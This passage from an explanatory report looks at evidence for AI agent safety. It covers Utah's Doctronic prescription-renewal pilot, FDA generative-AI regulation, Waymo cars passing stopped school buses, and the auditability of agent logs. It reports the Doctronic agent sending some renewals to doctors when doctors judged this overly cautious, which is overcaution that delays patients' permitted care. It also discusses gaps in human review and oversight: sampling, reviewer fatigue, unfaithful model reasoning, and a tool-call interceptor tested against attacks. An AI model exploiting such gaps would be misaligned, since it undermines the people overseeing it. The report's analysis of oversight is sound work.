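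The drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. Counting 250 patients across all 192 drugs gives an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Since common drugs will account for most requests, the agent could leave the first stage before a doctor has seen how it handles many of the others.

It is also unclear how many cases doctors will review in the second stage. The agreement requires them to review every case, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% for review. The agreement allows written amendments, so the plan may have changed.

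### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026), the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, although the latter calls the sample small. If there had been 250, the reported percentages would give roughly these results:

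| Agent's decision | Doctors' view | Cases out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 164 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second thought renewal appropriate | 11 |
| Renew | Neither thought renewal appropriate on the information gathered | 5 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 48 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought this overly cautious | 22 |

Some reports say that doctors agreed with the agent's renewals 91% of the time, and others say 97%. The first doctor agreed in 91% of cases, and the higher figure also includes cases that only the second doctor approved.

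But the second doctor read only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Suppose a second doctor had read every case and been as strict as the first, approving 91% overall. Six percentage points of those approvals would be cases the first doctor had questioned, so both doctors would have approved 85%. That figure is hypothetical, but it shows how much the 97% depends on how the company chose cases for a second reading.

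The reviewing doctors all worked with Doctronic, so unlike the raters in the first Penda study, they were checking their own company's product. They also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a new symptom, the case could look routine to them too.

The state's AI office has since started an independent review, which partly answers the criticism in the March JAMA Health Forum article that nobody planned an independent evaluation or intended to publish Doctronic's findings. The review would be most useful if its doctors interviewed some patients before seeing the agent's notes. Otherwise they could miss the same problems as the company's doctors.

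When the agent was overcautious, a patient waited unnecessarily for a doctor. The state's office welcomed the caution in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would involve the same kind of trade-off as moving the threshold in mammography software, and earlier reviews would be weaker evidence of how the agent behaves afterwards.

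The pilot was still in its first stage about seven months after it began. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) described further pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reported that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### What the trial can support

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between the agent and its doctors as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". If the first stage ends with 250 patients and no serious harm, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1.2% for the rate of serious harm. At 100,000 renewals a year, that limit would allow about 1,200 serious harms.

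Even this limit applies to the agent and a doctor working together. If a doctor stops a dangerous renewal, the patient isn't harmed and the record shows no harm. So the first stage is better for measuring how often doctors would have stopped a renewal than how many patients the agent would harm on its own.

The second stage could give the first direct evidence on harm, because renewals will reach patients before a doctor reviews them. If the agent again approves 72% of requests, and each patient makes one, it will approve about 720 renewals. If none caused serious harm, the rate of serious harm would be below about one in 240. That result could rule out a very dangerous agent, but not one that seriously harms one patient in a thousand.

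In the third stage, doctors would review so few renewals that they could easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the agent issues 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten dangerous renewals, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance. On average, doctors would see at most one of the ten, and the patient might already have taken the drug by then.

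All these calculations assume that somebody notices the harm and connects it with the renewal. Doctronic is required to report only the bad outcomes it becomes aware of. A patient whose kidneys slowly get worse on an unsuitable drug may go to a different doctor, who may never learn that an AI system renewed the prescription. Hospital and death records linked to the renewals would be better evidence of harm than complaints.

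Doctronic's earlier evidence doesn't fill the gap. The company told the state that its AI had matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. That figure comes from a study that both founders co-wrote, which tested whether the AI could diagnose a new complaint and suggest treatment. It didn't test whether the AI could tell when someone should stop taking a drug they had used for years.

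The trial can therefore show whether the process works technically, how often doctors question the agent's decisions, and whether serious problems are common. It can't yet show that the agent is safe without a doctor, or how its safety compares with that of ordinary renewals. To make that comparison, the reviewers would also need to judge renewals issued by human clinicians, without knowing whether a clinician or the agent had issued each one.

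### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects and new drug interactions. A patient who keeps renewing without these checks might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

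The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed doctor was still reviewing every decision. They said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the agent would have to show consistent safety before moving to the second stage. They also pointed out that the board's role was advisory.

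This was a good answer about the first stage, but the board had objected to a programme whose stated aim was to remove that review. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself establish that the tool is safe for independent use. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also rejected the idea that renewals are low-risk administrative work.

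The state dealt with the medical argument more fully on 6 May, in a memorandum by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). Critics had objected that the agent could not see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full record may also contain test results, new diagnoses and the reason a doctor stopped a drug. The office considered three options:

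- Require access to the full record, or a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician, before any renewal.
- Recommend one or the other, and record the patient's reason for declining.
- Change nothing.

It chose the second. The memorandum argues that human clinicians also often renew prescriptions with little information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without much review, and Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills from their own records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement might exclude the people who would benefit most. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

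That number is a poor measure of this agent's benefit. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, but that share includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a faster renewal doesn't help them. Utah says on its status page that it has no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most of them in later stages.

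The memorandum is also inconsistent about the drugs. The office defends its choice partly by saying that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes statins and the diabetes drug metformin, for which the memorandum says test results are relevant. The memorandum later proposes new laboratory requirements for several other drugs on the list. The office is more convincing when it concedes that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the agent handles.

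The office proposed some substantial changes, including removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of drugs the agent can renew. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it wanted the agent to ask about bleeding before every renewal. It also wanted current laboratory values on file before each of those renewals and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, it wanted a recent blood test and a doctor's visit at 90 days.

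A program outside the AI model can enforce the laboratory rule by refusing any renewal without a recent result. It can also check that the agent asked about bleeding, but not whether the patient understood the question. The laboratory rule therefore gives stronger protection than the bleeding question, provided Doctronic can get the results.

The dispute became less hostile over the summer. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board discussed forming a working group with the AI office on 18 June, and the office's director later told Fierce Healthcare that the board and the office had set one up. At the meeting, one board member reminded colleagues that the debate had begun with how to do this rather than whether to.

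### Where the FDA stands

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. When the pilot began, the FDA declined to comment and told Politico the matter was outside its purview. In July, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

The FDA already distinguishes between software that helps a clinician decide and software that it regulates as a medical device. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency considers how far a health professional can independently evaluate the software's output, and that its final guidance on decision support, published in January 2026, still makes this kind of distinction. A clinician using a tool like Penda's can evaluate its advice before acting, whereas in the third stage of Utah's pilot, usually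 nobody would evaluate the AI's decision before the prescription goes out.

On 18 August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI produces new text or images instead of choosing from fixed answers. The paper contains 26 questions for the public and creates no new rules. Its three main ideas concern risk, testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

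The FDA's discussion paper would grade risk by how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the levels of independence as information that doesn't direct an action, information that does, supervised action and fully autonomous action.

Doctronic's agent shows why both scales are useful but hard to apply. The agent's actions are supervised while a doctor approves every renewal. In the third stage they would be almost fully autonomous, even if the software had not changed, so a regulator would have to grade how the agent is supervised as well as the product. The consequences of a mistaken renewal also vary among the drugs the agent handles, and are usually less serious for an allergy tablet than for a blood thinner.

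Information can also be hard to distinguish from instruction. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that a long conversation may begin with general information and end by telling a patient what to do. It is considering whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes that advice less directive. Testers would need to examine whole conversations, because each answer might look harmless on its own.

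### Testing a device as if it were a clinician

The FDA's second idea is to assess a device's competence roughly as medical authorities assess doctors. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) quotes the FDA's reasoning that clinicians "are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". They pass examinations and then demonstrate their competence under supervision.

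FDA (2026) describes two corresponding parts of evaluating a device: benchmarking outside the clinic and confirmation within it. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) describes possible tests, such as whether the device recognises an emergency, keeps to its stated purpose and explains its uncertainty. To confirm the results, a developer might run the device on past cases, run it silently alongside normal care, have clinicians review its answers or carry out a clinical study.

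The comparison with doctors has some merit. Nobody can test a generative device on every conversation it might have, and a broad sample of important tasks is a better test than a long list of easy ones. Medical training also gives trainees more independence in steps, as Utah's pilot is meant to do with its AI.

But an examination is better evidence about a person than about a model. Examiners have long experience of how doctors who pass go on to perform, and a doctor who can manage a difficult case can usually manage an easier one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that a language model's failures can cluster at a few input values, which an examination may not include.

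A model's weaknesses also affect patients at every clinic that uses it, whereas a doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients. A supplier can update a model after it passes an examination, so authorities would have to ask whether the model in use is still the one that passed, which they don't have to ask about a doctor. The FDA's paper says that developers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product, particularly when another company supplies the model.

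International financial regulators considered treating AI agents as "synthetic employees" and then dropped the phrase. The FDA's comparison is more cautious because it borrows the methods used to assess doctors without saying that a device resembles one. It would be safer still if passing the assessment covered only a stated model, set of tools and use, like the reliability profiles proposed for banks.

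### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA's third idea is to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can catch rare harms that a study before release would probably miss. Suppose a device seriously harms one patient in 10,000. A study of 3,000 patients would have a 74% chance of finding no such harm. If a million people used the device in its first year, it would harm about 100 of them, which is enough for a good monitoring system to notice.

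But those people would be harmed while the regulator learned. If clinics recognised and reported one harm in ten, and the FDA acted after three reports, about 30 patients would on average have been harmed by then. That harm is easier to justify if patients would otherwise get no care than if the device only saves a clinic some time.

Monitoring also has to be able to detect the kind of harm a device might cause. Prescribing too much of a drug may produce a clear signal within days, but wrongly reassuring patients may leave no sign until an illness has advanced, as with missed cancers on mammograms. A sensible agreement would let a developer release a device on less evidence only if the likely harms were quick to appear and easy to trace. It would also state in advance which result would stop the device's use.

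Lawyers disagree somewhat about how new this approach is. Some argue, in an analysis published by Mondaq, that it would require dramatic changes to existing regulation and almost certainly new legislation. Others, in a second Mondaq analysis, emphasise that the FDA expects to keep its existing risk-based approach, and quote an agency official who says the goal is formal guidance. Both views can be right, because the agency could grade risk differently under current law but might need new powers to approve devices on much weaker evidence.

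The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to two generative systems that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists. The status helps developers through the agency's review but doesn't permit them to sell the systems. Because a doctor still checks each draft, these systems raise fewer difficulties than an agent that prescribes.

### Who is liable for a mistake

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, responded in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supported grading devices by how independently they act and what consequences they could have, but warned that poorly designed rules could delay useful products. The American Medical Association (AMA) has also called for oversight based on risk.

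Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is strong for faults inside the model, because a doctor can't test an AI system on 10,000 invented patients before using it, and a small clinic can't tell whether an update has made it worse.

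Other faults arise where people use the device, such as the late answers and unreliable alerts at Penda, and a developer can't prevent all of them without the clinic's help. Clinics would have less reason to watch for these faults if developers carried all the liability, but putting it all on clinicians would make them answer for errors they had no practical way of detecting.

Utah agreed not to discipline a doctor who is merely named as the prescriber on the agent's renewals and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

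However, Doctronic's terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Renewals cost $4, so the cap would normally be $200. If a court enforced that cap, the insurance would be almost worthless to an injured patient. In its May memorandum, the state's office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals issued in the pilot.

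## Waymo and the stopped school buses

Thousands of cars drive on American roads with nobody at the wheel, and most belong to Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. Waymo changed its software in November, but the violations continued. In one case, the car stopped correctly but then drove on because a person gave it the wrong answer.

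### How the car decides and what remote staff can do

A driverless car repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Perceive: software combines data from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a picture of the surroundings, such as a bus ahead with its stop arm out.
2. Predict: it estimates what each vehicle and pedestrian will do next.
3. Plan: it chooses a path and speed that should avoid collisions, obey traffic law and make progress.
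4. Act: it steers, brakes or accelerates.

A Waymo car is an agent whose tools are the steering, the brakes, the accelerator and a link to remote staff. It relies on trained models for much of its perception and prediction, so engineers can't tell from reading the software how the car will respond to every stopped school bus.

Waymo classes its system as Level 4, which means it does all the driving within set areas or conditions and must be able to stop safely without a driver taking over. When the software cannot determine what to do, it can request guidance from a remote worker. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Half were in Arizona and Michigan, and half were in the Philippines. They can advise the software but not drive the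 car. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, only a US-based team that responds to crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

Other companies also rely on such staff. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies and found that the workers' qualifications and response times varied widely.

### The update that caused the fault

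Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to the filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear the road.

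The feature for making way had existed without causing this problem until new code changed the conditions in which it operated. An old function at Knight Capital became dangerous in the same way.

In the first known case, on 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car slowing to 5 mph for a school bus and then continuing past the extended stop arm. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo pulled out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of a bus near students getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

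Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. The company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

Meanwhile, cameras on Austin's school buses recorded more violations. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the Austin school district (Austin ISD), lists 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may still have had the old software, because the rollout took until 17 November.

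That can't explain the later violations. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists four between 11 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. In January the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation.

Waymo's filing linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. By 20 November Austin alone had counted 19 violations, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Atlanta's schools knew of six by 5 December. The counts may differ partly because not every violation led to a citation. But the gap also suggests that the cars were passing buses for more than one reason. If so, the November fix could have fully removed the cause it targeted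 and still left others.

In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs, a transport researcher who had looked into the Austin cases, said that people were reporting different situations as if they were the same. He also said that once the company issued a patch, the fleet "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". Both statements may be true, but the second is less reassuring if many different errors can cause a car to pass a stopped bus.

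### 12 January: the car asks and a person answers wrongly

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives this sequence:

1. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
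2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo.
5. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

No crash occurred. The software had correctly stopped the car and requested help when it was uncertain, as a cautious designer would want, but human review then led the car to commit a violation.

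On East Oltorf Street, the car waited for a remote worker's answer and moved after getting it. The worker's advice therefore worked much like permission, although the title of Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the role as advisory.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker answered "No", and the right remedy would depend on the reason. The picture may have been poor, the worker may have misread the question, or they may have become less attentive after many routine questions.

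Even very accurate reviewers could produce violations at the rate Austin saw. If the cars meet 5,000 stopped buses a week and ask for help with one in ten, reviewers who wrongly clear one request in 500 would cause one violation a week. Waymo could measure the real error rate by mixing recordings with known answers into the reviewers' work, as Hsu and colleagues propose for people who review banks' agents.

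Waymo could also require two workers to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. But both would be looking at the same pictures, so they would often make the same mistake. A stricter rule would keep the car stationary until the bus moved off or stopped signalling, whatever a remote worker said. The car would still have to recognise the signals, which it did not do with certainty on 12 January, and it might wait indefinitely behind a parked bus that it had misclassified.

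### Whether to keep driving during school hours

In its November letter, the school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had complied (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to the district, Waymo refused (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

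Taking the cars off the road would have prevented further violations, whether the fault lay in the software or the remote staff. But Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service a day, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who crash more often according to Waymo's figures. The safety researcher Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating once it has documented proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. He adds in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars.

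Waymo accepted limits of this kind for other faults in 2026. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a repair, according to NHTSA (2026). It also restricted freeway driving after finding that cars might enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA recall notice. Waymo had no repair ready in those cases, but in Austin it believed the cars already had the repair, so the decision depended on how well anyone could tell whether the repair had worked.

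### Why the fix is hard to judge

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

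The query's purpose is to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). It is not a finding that the fix failed. The fix could have greatly reduced the rate of violations even if most incidents came after it. For example, if there were 20 violations in the nine weeks before the fix and 25 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA's filing marks the total count as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

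In January it was still unclear from the Austin school district's figures whether Waymo's cars had improved. The district recorded five more violations between its November letter and 12 January, a period with roughly five weeks of school. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, about 7.5 would have been expected, and there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing five or fewer. The count is therefore consistent with a modest improvement or none, or even with a large one if Waymo's cars were meeting many more buses by then.

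The failure rate depends on the number of school bus encounters as well as the number of violations. Waymo told CBS News in January that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. If they committed two violations a week, slightly more than Austin alone recorded, they would still handle nearly every encounter correctly. The failure rate would be one in 1,000 with 2,000 encounters a week, or one in 4,500 with 9,000.

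"Thousands" is too vague to support a much stronger conclusion. Waymo did not say how many of the encounters were in Austin, or whether they included buses that vehicles were not legally required to stop for, such as those on the other side of a divided highway. It also did not give separate figures for the weeks before and after the fix.

With exact figures, Waymo could check a repair fairly quickly. If violations had been running at two a week, about 15 weeks without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at least tenfold, provided the cars encountered as many stopped school buses as before. If the company had meanwhile routed its cars away from schools, the same record would be weak evidence that the software had improved. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered and the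 criteria the car or a remote worker could use to decide to pass one.

Waymo's statement about citations covers roughly 20 weeks of school, between March and early November. If citations had continued at one a week, the chance of none in that time would be about two in a billion, so either the cars improved considerably or fewer of their violations led to citations. In Austin, a citation requires a bus camera to capture the violation, a contractor's staff to select the video and the district's police to agree. Waymo found the September event through its own monitoring, and that event led to no citation. The company should therefore be able to say how many violations it has seen since March, which would be better evidence than the number of citations.

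### Comparing Waymo with human drivers around buses

Human drivers pass stopped buses too. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations by mid-January, and Waymo received 24 of them, about one in 290. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Neither Waymo nor the district has published that share, though Waymo says it is confident that its cars do better.

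Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, compared Waymo with human drivers. About 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo received 24. The comparison is not quite fair to Waymo, because one person drives one car and may seldom meet a school bus, while the company runs a fleet all day. But it does point to a real difference, because a citation may change how one person drives, whereas a software repair changes every Waymo at once and, if incomplete, leaves the same fault in every car.

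### A good crash record and a recurring fault

Waymo's overall crash record is strong. In December 2025 the company claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses by two technology publications support the general claim that the cars are safer.

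A peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) found similar results over 56.7 million driverless miles, with 85% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries than a human benchmark for the same areas. The research came from Waymo, and there were so few serious crashes that the true reduction could be considerably smaller. The data ended in January 2025, seven months before the software release that caused the school bus fault.

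Deaths are rarer still, so their rate takes far longer to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the fleet's fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

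According to NHTSA's investigation notice, Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, it would have reached nearly 240 million by November 2026, and the fleet's growth has probably taken the total higher. That is close to the 275 million target, but the target assumes no deaths, even in crashes that other drivers cause. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Counting that death raises the requirement to about 435 million. The American average also includes rural roads and highways, so it is an imperfect benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly in cities.

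A fleet could meet this target and still have a serious fault in one situation. Suppose Waymo's cars had 15 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. If a fault around school buses caused one more, the reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 85% to 84%. Yet children at bus stops could face a greater risk from Waymo's cars than from human drivers.

The school bus violations do not appear in the crash record because none led to a collision. Twenty-four violations without a collision show only that the chance of a collision per violation is probably below 12%. The true figure is likely to be much lower, since Waymo said in its recall report that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. This safeguard does not always prevent a collision. On 23 January a Waymo travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica braked but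 still hit a child, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB.

### What the rules require as proof

No federal rule requires an American company to prove that its driverless software drives safely before using it on public roads. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but these cover equipment such as brakes and lights, not how well software drives. NHTSA can then investigate defects and order recalls. It also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but this requirement doesn't cover a vehicle that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

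States add their own conditions. California requires permits, and Texas passed a law in 2025 introducing a state authorisation for driverless services. The Texas authorisation is based largely on companies' own statements that their vehicles can obey traffic law.

The United Nations has drafted a more demanding regulation, which a working party approved in January 2026 and sent to the UN's forum on vehicle rules for a vote in June. Automated driving systems would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and show that they have sound procedures for managing safety. Authorities would check these claims through audits and tests, and manufacturers would have to monitor their vehicles in use and report safety problems. There is also a version for countries where manufacturers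 certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, but it would take effect in the US only if the government made it a national rule.

In the school bus case, the monitoring requirement would matter most. The August update changed cars that had already driven about 100 million miles, so a safety case written before the update would not have described their new behaviour. Much would also depend on how authorities applied the standard of a competent and careful driver. Waymo could probably meet that standard on average across all its driving, but to show that it meets it around school buses, it would need to produce the count of encounters that NHTSA asked for.

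## What logs and stated reasons can show after an agent has acted

On East Oltorf Street in Austin, investigators could establish that the Waymo had stopped for the school bus, asked a remote worker about it and then driven on. They could also establish who had cleared it to go. They had not yet established why the worker answered "No". Investigators face the same three questions when an AI agent causes harm, and each question calls for a different record:

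| Question | Record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Action log | It may omit actions, or the details needed to reconstruct them |
| Who or what authorised it? | Identity and permission records | They may identify an access token but not whoever used it |
| Why did the agent do it? | The model's written reasoning | It may leave out what actually influenced the model |

The written reasoning is the weakest of these records because an investigator has little to compare it with. Investigators can check an action log against the records of the service the agent used. At PocketOS, for example, Railway's statement quoted the same deletion request that the agent had reported. But nobody can look up the real reason for an action in a model's billions of numbers and compare it with the reason the model wrote down.

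Permission records have gaps too. The npm registry accepted the unauthorised Cline release because it came with a valid token, and nobody has shown how the thief obtained the token. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem when agents delegate work to each other. Under Agent2Agent, a widely used protocol for this, an agent can identify only its immediate caller. If a manager's agent asks a second agent to have a third send a payment, the third can't tell that the request began with the manager. Standards for passing along a signed chain of authority exist, but the agent protocols make them optional.

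### What makes an agent auditable

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They call a run of an agent auditable, relative to a given set of rules, if its record meets chosen thresholds on five conditions:

- Actions: the relevant actions appear in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- Context: the record covers retries, approvals, fallbacks and handovers between agents.
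- Rules: a program can determine from the record whether the agent followed each rule.
- Responsibility: the record links each action to everyone and everything involved, back to whoever started the task.
- Integrity: the record has enough protection against unnoticed changes.

A log can list every action an agent took but leave out important details. Suppose an agent makes 100 database queries, and the log lists all of them but keeps only two of the five details needed to reconstruct each one. The log covers 100% of the actions, but its record fidelity, the researchers' measure of detail, would be 40%.

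One missing detail can also make a rule impossible to check. If a company requires approval before an agent deletes anything, but the log doesn't record approvals, an auditor can't tell whether any deletion complied, no matter how many are logged. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or there isn't enough evidence in the record to decide.

None of the five conditions concerns why the model chose an action. A company could meet them all and still be unable to predict what its agent will do. The definition covers only rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires approval", and not rules that call for judgement, such as "never disclose information that could identify a customer". The researchers also do not say how high the thresholds should be.

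### Three tests of the idea

To find out how far current agents are from this standard, Nian and colleagues used a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, which write software. The scan, which examined the code without running it, reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accepted a model's output without checking it.

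These findings are security problems and don't directly measure what the projects logged. The researchers argue that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but only indirect evidence. The count may also be too high. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the program's highest confidence category. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the program, it reported 680 problems, but an automatic review classed 615 of them as probable false alarms. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its plug-ins, so the other projects may have a lower false-alarm rate.

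The second test evaluated Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the decision. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible when a model takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

Speed is therefore not a good reason to leave out such checks, but the evidence that Aegis stops attacks is weaker. Aegis missed none of the 48 attacks, which puts its miss rate below about 6% by the 3/n rule, but only for attacks like those the researchers selected. If its false alarms were independent, an agent that made 50 harmless calls per task would trigger at least one on about 45% of tasks, and a reviewer who sees that many may start approving calls without reading them.

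The third test measured what an auditor can recover when the logs are missing. It used a method from *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper by some of the same researchers. Each agent gets a secret key that makes certain words slightly more likely in its writing. An auditor who holds the keys can work out which agent probably wrote each passage. In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of the text fragments to the right agent.

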